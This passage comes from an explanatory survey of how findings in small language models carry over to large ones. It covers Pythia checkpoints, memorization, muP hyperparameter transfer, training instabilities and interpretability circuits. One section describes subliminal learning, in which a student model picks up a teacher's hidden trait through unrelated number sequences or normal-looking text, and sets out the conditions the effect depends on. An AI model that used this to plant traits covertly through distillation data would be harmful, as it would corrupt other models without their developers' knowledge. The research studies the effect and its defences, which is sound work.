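Following a model through its checkpoints takes much less compute, because the researcher runs existing models without training any. Biderman and colleagues used this method to study the term-frequency effect, which they reported only in models of at least 2.8 billion parameters and after 65,000 training steps. In one task, they had each model multiply a number from 0 to 99 by a number from 1 to 50, and counted how often the first number had occurred in the text the checkpoint had been trained on. They then compared accuracy on the most frequent and least frequent tenths of these first numbers.

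The table gives the gap in percentage points when the prompt included four worked examples.

| Training step | 160 million | 1.0 billion | 2.8 billion | 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

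The gap between the two smaller and the two larger models is large and grows throughout training. It had already reached about 30 points by step 39,000, so on this task the change at 65,000 steps looks less sudden than Biderman and colleagues suggest.

The threshold of 2.8 billion parameters also depends on the prompt. When the prompt had no worked examples, the 2.8-billion model's gap never rose above 11 points and ended at 4.0, while the 12-billion model's gap reached 42.2. A researcher who had used only that prompt would have put the threshold higher.

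Part of the explanation is that models below a billion parameters did badly on arithmetic, even late in training and with 16 examples in the prompt. If a model gets nearly every answer wrong, its accuracy on frequent and rare numbers must be similar. The result therefore doesn't show that frequency is unimportant to how small models learn. An easier task might reveal the same effect in them.

The experiment also does not prove that frequency causes accuracy, because numbers such as 10 are both common in text and easy to multiply by. To separate the effect of frequency from that of ease, a researcher could follow the method of the pronoun experiment, making some hard numbers more common in the last part of training and checking whether accuracy on them improves.

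### Memorization and early warning

Language models can repeat training text word for word, which is a problem if the text is private. Some of the Pythia group expected a model to memorize more of the text that comes late in training, since it has had less time to absorb that text into its general knowledge. If so, developers could protect sensitive text by moving it to the start of training.

To test this, Biderman and colleagues gave the 12-billion models the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorized if the model produced the next 32 exactly. They picked 32 largely arbitrarily, because testing all reasonable lengths would have cost about as much as retraining the suite. Then they compared the number of memorized sequences per batch with a Poisson distribution:

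P(n) = λⁿ × e^(−λ) / n!

The Poisson distribution gives the probability of finding n memorized sequences in a batch if they occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per batch. If λ were 2, about 14% of batches would contain none. If models memorized late text more readily, later batches would contain more memorized sequences and the distribution would not fit. It fitted extremely well, with and without duplicate documents in the data, so the order of the text had little effect on memorization.

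The group concluded that moving sensitive text to a different point in the training order will not prevent memorization. They still suggested putting it at the start, so that a developer can check a partly trained model for memorization before the run ends.

That advice works only if an early checkpoint memorizes the same sequences as the finished model. A constant memorization rate doesn't guarantee this, because a model could forget some sequences and memorize others while the total per batch stayed the same. Using a small model to predict what a large one will memorize has a similar problem. Suppose a 12-billion-parameter model memorizes 1,000 sequences, and a small model trained on the same data memorizes 300, of which 240 are among the 1,000. The small model's precision is 240/300, or 80%, so most of its warnings are correct. Its recall is 240/1,000, or 24%, so it misses about three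 quarters of the sequences the large model memorizes. A developer who wants to keep private text out of a model's answers needs high recall, which even a perfect forecast of how many sequences the model will memorize doesn't measure.

### Learning phases across model families

A result that holds in several model families is less likely to come from one training recipe. Michaelov and colleagues studied more than 1,400 checkpoints to find out whether different models go through the same stages as they learn to predict words.

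They compared each model's predictions with n-gram probabilities, which come from counting how often words follow one another in the training text. A unigram probability is how common a word is. A bigram probability depends on the word before it, so "York" is very likely after "New". The longest sequences they counted were five words.

Early in training, the models' predictions most resembled unigram probabilities. That resemblance then weakened as the predictions moved closer to bigram probabilities, then trigram probabilities, and so on. The order was the same in Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and in two sizes of GPT-2 that another group had trained on different text. By the end of training, larger models' predictions were further from short n-gram probabilities than smaller models' were. Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the surrounding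 words together accounted for up to 98% of the variation in a model's predictions.

To compare architectures, the group trained 18 models with between 130 and 169 million parameters, using six seeds each for a transformer, Mamba and the recurrent network RWKV. Models with the same seed were trained on the same text at each step. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of every pair of models had a correlation of at least 0.93. But the group trained them on only about 2 billion tokens, as much as Pythia models process in 1,000 steps. The study therefore compares different sizes only for transformers, and different architectures only at one small size, so it doesn't show whether a large Mamba model would go through the same phases.

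The phases are still a good candidate for a scale-independent mechanism. Common words and familiar sequences are likely to occur again, so learning them helps any model predict the next word. This argument doesn't apply to behaviours such as deception that the training objective doesn't directly reward.

### The order in which models learn skills

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, asked a similar question about skills. They tested models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks such as copying a string, finding a country's capital or turning a verb into its "-ing" form. Some tasks combine others, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then putting it in capitals. For each model, they ranked the tasks by the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed 80%.

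They compared rankings with Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of tasks and d is the difference between a task's ranks in the two models. The value of ρ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. If two rankings of five tasks differ only in the order of one neighbouring pair, ρ is 0.9.

Across 45 pairs of models, the average was 0.81 and the lowest was 0.64. Copying came first, followed by simple text operations, facts, and finally multi-step arithmetic. Combined tasks usually came no earlier than their parts, but 22 of 76 cases were exceptions.

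The agreement tended to be weaker between models further apart in size. In the OLMo 2 series, the correlation was 0.93 between the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, but only 0.72 between the 1- and 13-billion ones. In Pythia, the correlation with the 12-billion model was 0.91 for the 2.8-billion model and 0.79 for the 410-million one. A small model is therefore a fair guide to the order in which a larger one learns simple skills.

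The result also depends on how the researcher defines learning a skill. When Liu and colleagues counted a task as learned once a model reached 80% of its own best score, the average correlation fell to 0.50 and the lowest to 0.08. They prefer the fixed threshold because a model whose best score is very low can reach 80% of it without being able to do the task. This is a sensible reason, but under the fixed threshold, all the tasks a model never learns tie for last place in its ranking, so two models that fail the same tasks appear to agree about them. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect which tasks are too hard for models of this size.

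### Three trends from one set of models

A group can build a suite without much hardware. For *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained five sizes of Chinese-Pythia, from 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on two A100s. They reduced the compute needed by training on 30 billion tokens, a tenth of the number used for Pythia, and plan to release the models when the paper is published.

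One study examined whether language models can predict how long people look at each word as they read Chinese. Surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives a word, is high for unexpected words, which people tend to look at for longer. Earlier studies of English reading had found that larger models predict reading times worse than smaller ones.

Zhu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to reading times with and without surprisal, and measured how much surprisal improved the fit. The table gives the improvement for total reading time, averaged over checkpoints from later in training. The collections differ in size, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

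| Collection | 14 million | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GECO-CN, a detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| HKP, news reports | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| MECO, encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models did better on the novel and worse on the encyclopedia-style passages, and a medium-sized model did best on the news. The same five models produced all three trends, so the differences must come from the texts or their readers, not from how the group trained the models. A researcher with only one of the collections could have reported any of the three trends, depending on which collection it was.

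N-gram phases may explain this. On the news and encyclopedia-style passages, checkpoints whose surprisal stayed closer to n-gram statistics predicted reading times better, and larger models move further from those statistics as they train. The novel didn't fit this account, but its readers were also different people from those who read the other two collections, so it's impossible to tell from the suite alone whether the genre or the readers reversed the trend.

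## Theories that predict how a result changes with size

Open suites show how a behaviour changes across the sizes their developers trained, but a researcher still has to extrapolate beyond them. Theory can reduce the error in that extrapolation. In the invented loss example, three measurements fitted two curves about equally well, and the wrong curve missed the loss at 16 billion parameters by 0.09 because the researcher had to estimate the exponent. Suppose someone had proved that the exponent is 0.25. Two measurements, 3.60 at 4 million parameters and 2.81 at 64 million (the second is 0.01 too high), would then give the curve 2.02 + 1.58 × (p/4M)^−0.25, which is within 0.02 of the true loss at 16 billion.

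### The argument from derivation

1. A derivation shows that, under stated assumptions, a result does not depend on model size, or depends on it in a known way.
2. In small models the result appears when the assumptions hold and disappears when the researcher breaks one.
3. The large model meets the assumptions too.
4. So the result appears in the large model, at the strength the derivation gives.

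In this argument the small experiments test the derivation, so a very small model can be nearly as useful as a medium-sized one. But the argument can fail. Proofs often assume an infinitely wide network or a single tiny training step, which no developer uses. An approximation that becomes exact only in the limit may be inaccurate for a small model. A derivation may establish the direction of an effect but not its strength, so the effect could be real but too weak to matter. Something that arises only in large models may also cancel the effect.

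### Why good settings drift with width

This argument is most useful in practice for choosing hyperparameters. A transformer's width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token. *Tensor Programs V* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) explains why the best learning rate changes with width under standard settings, and how to rescale those settings so that the best learning rate stays the same.

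A layer mostly computes weighted sums, and the size of a sum depends on how many terms it has. If the terms are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, a sum of n of them has a typical size of √n. Suppose a researcher tunes a multiplier c for a sum of 100 terms and finds that 0.2 works best. The scaled sum then has a typical size of c × √n = 2, which should stay the same as n grows. The best multiplier for a sum of 10,000 terms is therefore about 0.02, and copying 0.2 would make the result ten times too large.

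Training adds a second problem. Take a tiny network whose output is (V·U)x, where x is the input and U and V are lists of n weights. Standard settings start the weights in U with variance 1 and those in V with variance 1/n, which gives the output a reasonable size at first. After one step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 1, the output becomes

f(x) = (V·U + θ U·U + θ V·V + θ² U·V) x

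where θ depends on the data and the error. U·U is a sum of n squares that average 1, so it is about n. If θ is 0.01, the second term is about 2.6 at width 256 and 41 at width 4,096. A learning rate that suited the narrow network would wreck the wide one.

Lowering the learning rate everywhere would leave some parts of a transformer barely learning, such as the word embeddings at its input, because they change by the same amount per step at any width. Yang and Hu's group therefore rescaled each type of layer separately, a scheme called maximal update parametrization (μP). In the tiny network, V starts with variance 1/n² and gets a learning rate of 1/n, while U gets a learning rate of n. The two troublesome terms are then each about θ, or 0.01, at any width.

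Developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimizer that moves every weight by roughly the learning rate, regardless of the size of its gradient. Each output of a hidden layer of width n sums over n inputs, so if all n weights move in a useful direction, the sum changes by about n times the learning rate. To keep this change the same size as width grows, the learning rate must shrink as 1/n. Going from width 256 to 4,096 multiplies n by 16, so a hidden-layer learning rate of 0.001 becomes 0.0000625.

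| Weights | Starting variance, standard | Starting variance, μP | Adam learning rate, standard | Adam learning rate, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden | ÷ 16 | ÷ 16 | unchanged | ÷ 16 |
| Output | ÷ 16 | ÷ 256 | unchanged | ÷ 16 |

The table covers the same increase from 256 to 4,096. In a transformer, μP also divides attention scores by the dimension of the query and key vectors, whereas the standard design divides by the square root of that dimension.

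### Tuning a 6.7-billion-parameter model with a 40-million one

With μP, a researcher can tune a small model and copy its settings to a large one. Yang and colleagues tried this on the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, which has a width of 4,096. They searched for good settings on a version with a width of 256 and about 40 million parameters, then used them for the full model. The search used 7% as much compute as the pretraining run.

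The resulting model reached a validation loss of 1.98, against 2.03 for a rerun with the original GPT-3 settings, and performed about as well overall as the original GPT-3 model twice its size. The comparison with the rerun is not clean, because the rerun mistakenly used a different method of encoding token positions and the μP model used higher-precision arithmetic, without which its training kept diverging. A 40-million-parameter translation model provides better evidence that μP itself matters. When the group copied settings from a version a quarter as wide, training diverged under the standard scheme. Under μP, the copied settings did slightly better than settings tuned directly on the full model with the same compute.

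A search using 7% of the pretraining compute would take about 12 days on four A100s, based on Khandelwal's timings for a Pythia model of similar size. Most academics would still lack the compute for the full pretraining run that follows. For a group that trains its own models at several sizes, μP also removes much of the mistuning that bent the line in Kaplan's experiments, without a separate search at every size.

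The theory covers which settings work well, not how the trained model behaves. Yang's group points out that transferring settings is useful only if the best settings stop changing at a width where the model still improves as it gets wider. Otherwise, nobody would need the large model. They found such widths in practice but could not explain why they exist. A researcher therefore can't use μP to argue that a 40-million-parameter model will act like a 6.7-billion-parameter one.

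### Depth and training length

The derivation covered width, and for depth and training length Yang's group relied on experiments alone. Later researchers found failures in both.

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, so a deeper model adds more. A common correction multiplies each layer's contribution by m^−α, where m is the ratio of the new depth to the old one and α is between 0.5 and 1. With four times as many layers, each contribution shrinks to a half if α is 0.5 and to a quarter if α is 1. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Don't be lazy* that good settings changed with depth under the standard parameterization, under μP and with α = 0.5. With α = 1, the settings carried over from 2 layers to 128.

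Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, could not reproduce the failure at 0.5, because settings transferred with either value in their tests at Apple. They noticed that the public code from Dey's group used the same value of one Adam setting for every weight, against the group's own advice. If that caused the failure, the dispute is about software, and it shows how easily an implementation detail can make a test of a scaling theory fail.

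Training length caused a clearer failure. The Apple group found that the best learning rate falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps, so a run four times as long needs half the learning rate. When they kept the number of steps constant and put more text into each one, the learning rate carried over almost perfectly. They expect this fix to fail when batches get very large, and they tested it on one dataset with one shape of learning-rate schedule. When they compared 4,842 schedules at five training lengths, the best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best one for a longer run. So a researcher who saves compute by stopping long runs early to compare settings may pick the wrong ones.

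They also tuned the settings of each part of a 50-million-parameter model separately. A model with one shared set of settings needed 2.3 times as much training to match the result. At 1.3 billion parameters and about 420 times the compute, the same separately tuned settings still helped, but only by a factor of about 1.3. The group doesn't know whether the settings transferred imperfectly or the benefit shrinks with size.

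### Causing a large model's problems in a small one

Teams that train very large transformers have reported runs that fail with settings that worked at smaller sizes. Studying these failures at full size would take enormous compute, but Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reproduced two kinds of failure in small models by raising the learning rate (*Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*).

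One is attention-logit growth. To compute how much one token attends to another, a transformer multiplies a "query" vector from the first by a "key" vector from the second, which gives a score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the queries and keys both grow threefold, the scores grow ninefold, to 18, 9 and 0, and the highest-scoring token gets 99.99%. The layer can then attend to only one token at a time, and training can fail. Google researchers had met this problem in a 22-billion-parameter image model and solved it by rescaling the queries and keys before multiplying them (qk-layernorm).

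Wortsman's group at Google DeepMind saw the same growth in much smaller language models trained at high learning rates. Larger models diverged at lower learning rates. With qk-layernorm, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a very high learning rate of 0.3.

The other failure is output-logit divergence. A model turns its output logits into probabilities with

pᵢ = e^(yᵢ) / Z, where Z = Σ e^(yⱼ)

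Subtracting 100 from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't stop the logits from all drifting in the same direction. Towards the end of training they can become very negative. Z-loss counters this by adding 0.0001 × (ln Z)² to the loss, where Z is the sum of the exponentiated logits. The penalty is negligible when ln Z is −1, but it is 1 when ln Z is −100, which is enough to pull the logits back. The group reproduced this drift in a model with only 2.4 million parameters at a learning rate of 0.1, and z-loss fixed it.

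A high learning rate in a small model increases the same internal quantity that greater size does. The evidence for a shared cause is that this quantity grows too large in both cases and the same remedy works. The small model is therefore useful only for studying problems that this quantity causes. Wortsman and colleagues limit their claim to slow divergence and exclude the sudden spikes in loss that also occur in large runs.

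They then measured the largest attention logit early in training at several sizes and fitted a curve to it. Every run in which it had passed 10,000 had diverged, and they predicted from the curve that a 4.8-billion-parameter model would pass that value at a learning rate of 0.01. They trained the model without qk-layernorm, and it diverged, with its largest logit close to the predicted value. A successful prediction like this is much better evidence than a curve fitted to finished runs, though the new model was only the next size up.

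μP did not replace either remedy. In Wortsman's tests a simple version kept the best learning rate constant as models grew, but did not widen the range of learning rates that worked. Larger models were more sensitive to the learning rate throughout, which seems to contradict Lourie's finding that tuning gets easier with size. The measures differ, however. Wortsman's group averaged over a thousandfold range that included failed runs, while Lourie's looked at settings close to the best ones.

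### Subliminal learning and its theorem

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated data, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. When they fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same original model, on those numbers, it began naming owls as its favourite animal. They supported the finding with a theorem that does not depend on model size.

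Kitkana and Arora (2026) restate the theorem in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The theorem covers a teacher and student that start from the same parameters and take one step of gradient descent.

1. The teacher takes a small step on some task. Its parameters change by −εg, where g is the gradient of the task loss and ε is the step size.
2. On any input at all, this changes the teacher's outputs by about −εJg. J is the table of how much each output changes when each parameter changes.
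3. The student, still at the starting point, takes a step of size η to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. This moves its parameters by −ηε JᵀJg.
4. The student's loss on the teacher's task changes by about g · (−ηε JᵀJg) = −ηε |Jg|².

The student's loss on the teacher's task can't rise, whatever the inputs were, because a square is never negative. For example, suppose a model has two parameters, with g = (3, 1), and a single output whose derivatives are (1, −2). Then Jg = 3 − 2 = 1. The student moves by −ηε(1, −2), so its second parameter moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but its loss on the teacher's task still falls by ηε.

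Since the student and teacher start from the same point, their outputs differ only because of the teacher's step. If the student had started elsewhere, their outputs would also differ for unrelated reasons, and correcting those differences could raise or lower the task loss. The guarantee is also weak. If the output's derivatives were (1, −3), Jg would be 0 and the student would learn nothing about the task.

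The small test uses an image classifier for handwritten digits. In Kitkana and Arora's version, it has about 270,000 parameters and 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three that mean nothing. The teacher trains on the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial parameters as the teacher and learns only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. Across 100 seeds, the students classified real digits with an average accuracy of 55%, ranging from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give 10%.

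The theorem does not cover the many steps those students took. Kitkana and Arora found that the student's updates still pointed towards the teacher's task on 78% of steps, though only very slightly. When they removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. The cause identified by the theorem therefore continued to act after the first step, at least in this network. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) derive the one-step guarantee in another way and argue that part of it holds over many steps. Their analysis also implies that transfer weakens when there are few meaningless outputs.

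### From the digit classifier to language models

The language-model experiment departs from the theorem in several ways. The student learns from sampled text rather than the teacher's full outputs, and it takes many steps with Adam. In the main version, the teacher differs from the student only in its prompt, so it has not taken a training step. Cloud's group also found the effect with a teacher they had fine-tuned to have the preference.

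Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) partly close this last gap in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the prompt acts much like adding one fixed vector to the model's internal activity, and that fine-tuning on the numbers builds a similar vector into the student. But in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the preference appeared only when they trained a small add-on to the weights (LoRA) with an optimizer such as Adam, not when they trained all the weights or used plain gradient descent. In Cloud's small networks, a single step of plain gradient descent was enough.

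Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate sizes of the add-on and vanished under full fine-tuning. It also depended on the prompt. A student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher named wolves 50% of the time when tested with the system prompt used in training, but only 13% of the time with no system prompt. The untrained model named wolves 9% of the time.

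*Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, attributes most of this to tuning and data. Its experiments on the same 7-billion-parameter model found the effect at every size of add-on once each size had its own learning rate and enough examples. Full fine-tuning also produced the effect, but needed up to a million examples, where earlier groups had used about 10,000. In one such run, the probability of the answer "cat" rose smoothly from the start, but the model did not give that answer during the first thousand steps. The post is preliminary, but it fits the theorem better than the claim of an artifact does, because training can push a model slightly in the right direction long before its answers change.

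The theorem is compatible with both sets of results because it only rules out a push in the wrong direction. It doesn't give the strength of the push, so it can't predict how often a frontier model would pick up a trait or how much data that would take. The positive results on large models come mainly from GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which Cloud's group fine-tuned through OpenAI's interface. OpenAI publishes neither the sizes of these models nor its fine-tuning procedure, so these results can't show how the effect changes with size. The small-classifier result most likely to carry over is the need for a shared starting point. Cloud's group found that the trait rarely passed between different base models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) suggests this is because the link between a trait and a pattern of numbers is essentially an accident of one model's weights,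 so another model doesn't share it.

A developer could therefore reduce the risk by distilling from a teacher with a different base model, but this is not guaranteed to be safe, because the theorem shows only that a shared starting point is enough for the effect, not that it is necessary. The post *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports, with some caveats, experiments that transferred positive sentiment towards New York City, Stalin and other subjects between model families, using normal-looking text instead of numbers.

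## Internal mechanisms compared across model sizes

Few behaviours are covered by a theorem like the one for subliminal learning. For most others, a researcher who expects a small model's result to hold in a large one can check whether similar parts of the two models do the same job. Interpretability researchers call a set of parts that together do a particular job a circuit.

### How to find and test a circuit

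A transformer layer contains attention heads, which copy information from some earlier tokens to the current position, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. A circuit is a small set of heads and MLPs, with the connections between them, that together carry out a task. Under the definition in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), a circuit generally makes up no more than 5% of the model. The model can't do the task without the circuit, but still can when researchers disable everything else.

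A common test case is indirect object identification. After "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Researchers test a proposed circuit by activation patching:

1. They run the model on a corrupted sentence, in which Mary gives the drink and the right answer is John, and record the output of every component (its activations).
2. They run the model on the original sentence, but replace all activations outside the circuit with the recorded ones.
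3. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is enough to do the task.

They score the result with a formula that Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

For example, m could be the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". M is the whole model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with everything corrupted. If m is 4 for M, 3 for C and −1 for ∅, faithfulness is (3 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 4/5, or 0.8.

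Researchers can also remove single heads, which they call ablation. Both methods can mislead, because other components sometimes compensate for a missing one.

### Induction heads

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes the induction head, which is part of the best-known circuit in language models. An induction head completes a pattern that has already occurred in the text. For example, after "Anna Rossi smiled. Anna", it makes the model more likely to predict "Rossi".

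1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Rossi" now records that "Anna" came before.
2. At the second "Anna", the induction head, in a later layer, searches for a position that records "Anna" as the token before it, and finds "Rossi".
3. It copies "Rossi" to the output, which makes "Rossi" a more likely next token.

Induction heads work for any pair of tokens, even random ones. They normally need two layers, because an induction head uses an earlier head's output. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proved that training a simplified transformer moves its parameters within only 19 dimensions. In the paper's experiments, the time until an induction head appeared grew with the square of the context length.

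Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads do most of the in-context learning in transformers of any size. They defined in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, and measured it as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. They studied 34 models, from tiny single-layer ones to one with 13 billion parameters. The table shows how they graded their evidence that induction heads do most of the in-context learning.

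| Evidence | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads and the ability appear together | medium | medium | medium |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | medium | medium | weak |
| Removing the heads removes the ability | strong | medium | none |
| The same heads also do abstract tasks | none | none | plausibility |
| Similar measurements at every size | none | none | analogy |

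Ablation gave the strongest evidence, showing that induction heads produced almost all the in-context learning in models with up to six layers and no MLPs. Olsson's group also changed the architecture so that a head could match on the previous token directly, which made one layer enough to form an induction head. One-layer models with this change learned in context, which ordinary one-layer models hardly do.

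Olsson and colleagues had no complete ablations for the models with 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and at most 15 checkpoints for each. Induction heads appeared early in these models' training, in the same window as in-context learning, but another mechanism could have formed then. The in-context learning score was about 0.4 at every size. Since a larger model already predicts the 50th token better, Olsson and colleagues suspect that it may need additional mechanisms to make the same gain later in the context, and a constant score would not reveal them.

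So the statement that a large model "has induction heads too" can mean four different things, and each needs its own evidence.

1. The mechanism exists in the large model. A researcher can look for heads with the right attention pattern.
2. It is active, so removing it changes the model's output.
3. It explains the behaviour, so most of the ability survives when everything else is disabled.
4. Nothing new has taken over. No mechanism that small models lack does the same job or cancels the effect. To test this, a researcher has to search the rest of the model, or at least remove the known circuit and check that the ability disappears.

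### Function-vector heads

In 2023 two groups found attention heads that encode which task the examples in a prompt demonstrate. If a prompt pairs countries with their capitals, these heads produce a "function vector" that makes the model name capitals even without examples. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares these heads with induction heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt gave each model ten worked examples and a new question, then measured accuracy after ablating between 1% and 20% of the heads.

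Induction heads and function-vector heads barely overlapped, but heads that scored high as one kind also tended to score fairly high as the other. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, models above a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as when they ablated random heads. When they ablated function-vector heads but spared induction heads, accuracy fell sharply, and the difference grew with model size. The two kinds mattered about equally in the 70-million-parameter model, so a researcher who studied only that model would not have seen that function-vector heads matter more in larger ones.

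Whether induction heads or function-vector heads matter more depends on the measure. Induction heads mattered more on Olsson's measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens, in models above 345 million parameters, though less clearly as size grew. Induction heads therefore remain active in the larger models, but they do not explain how those models learn from examples.

It is less clear whether function vectors are a new mechanism. In the Pythia models, induction heads formed around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000, and many of the function-vector heads had started out as induction heads. Olsson's group had included "fuzzy" pattern completion in its hypothesis, and *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes heads that perform induction on abstract patterns and whose output can be seen as a function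 vector. If induction is defined broadly enough, function-vector heads still perform it, so no new mechanism has replaced it.

Two other experiments show that reliance on induction heads varies between models. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all induction heads reduced performance on artificial token sequences to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but not in a model with 3 billion. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found that models built by adding layers or by running the same layers repeatedly relied more on induction heads than a standard model did. In all of these models, function-vector heads mattered more than induction heads for learning from examples.

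### The same algorithm in different heads

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits across the training checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The study used four simple tasks, including indirect object identification (the John and Mary task), and searched at each checkpoint for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

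On the names task, they found three steps:

1. Some heads, including induction heads, detect that John has already appeared.
2. Other heads use this to steer later heads away from John.
3. Name-mover heads then attend to Mary and copy her name, while copy-suppression heads make the repeated name less likely.

Once the algorithm had formed, it stayed the same throughout training and across models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The expected attention heads generally accounted for more than half of the measured effect at each step of the algorithm, and for more than 70% at the last step. But the heads that carried it out changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head learned to move names after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion, while performance on the task held steady. The smallest of these circuits also lacked a kind of head that the others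 used to detect repeated names.

A researcher therefore can't expect head 6 of layer 4 to do the same job in another model, or even in a later checkpoint of the same model. It makes more sense to look for the role, though the depth at which a role appears can also change. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) studied how models link a word such as "what" to the verb it belongs to. Different sizes of Pythia and Gemma 3 each had a shared mechanism for this, but it was in earlier layers in models with more layers.

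Tigges and colleagues also found that larger models had larger circuits, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and the number of components in the circuit. This may only be because larger models have more components. Tigges and colleagues left the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models out of the circuit search because including them would have taken too much compute, and they warn that harder tasks, which small models can't do, may allow a wider range of algorithms.

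### Differences between model families

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) tested three sizes each of Pythia and Qwen2.5. He removed attention heads in order, starting with the most important, and counted how many he had to remove to eliminate 80% of an ability.

| Model | Total heads (Pythia) | Names | Repeated random tokens | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 5 | over 20 | 135 |
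| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Model family mattered much more than model size. Venkatesh attributes the difference between families to Qwen's grouped-query attention, in which several heads share some of their weights, but acknowledges that the families also differ in training data and recipe. He concludes that Pythia's induction circuit spreads out with scale because the number of heads in it rises from 22 to 28. But the circuit's share of all heads falls from 6% to 3%.

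The Qwen results need a further check. In the two larger models, the decisive head for both names and facts is in the first layer, which feeds every later one. Removing that head may damage the model in general, and the controls can't rule this out because they removed heads from other layers. For facts in the smallest Qwen model, the count is eight in the text but one in the table.

Venkatesh and Tigges disagree about induction in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. Tigges and colleagues report that its induction heads feed the names circuit, while Venkatesh found no working induction circuit, because the model did much worse than guessing on his random tokens. But its best head scored 0.67, which appears to be the share of attention it gave to the right token. If so, the head attends to the right token, but the model makes little use of it in that test. An attention pattern is weak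 evidence of a causal role, which is the point of the title *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026). That paper reports that the smallest GPT-2 model, in which researchers first mapped the names circuit, gave the right name as its top answer only 13% of the time.

The circuit found in a model can also depend on which version of a task is used. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for 32 variants of four tasks, such as active and passive sentences about names. A circuit found on one variant often failed on another. For some pairs of variants in the names task, neither variant's circuit worked on the other in any of the three models tested. Researchers who find different circuits in a small and a large model should therefore check that they used the same variant before attributing the difference to size.

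### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

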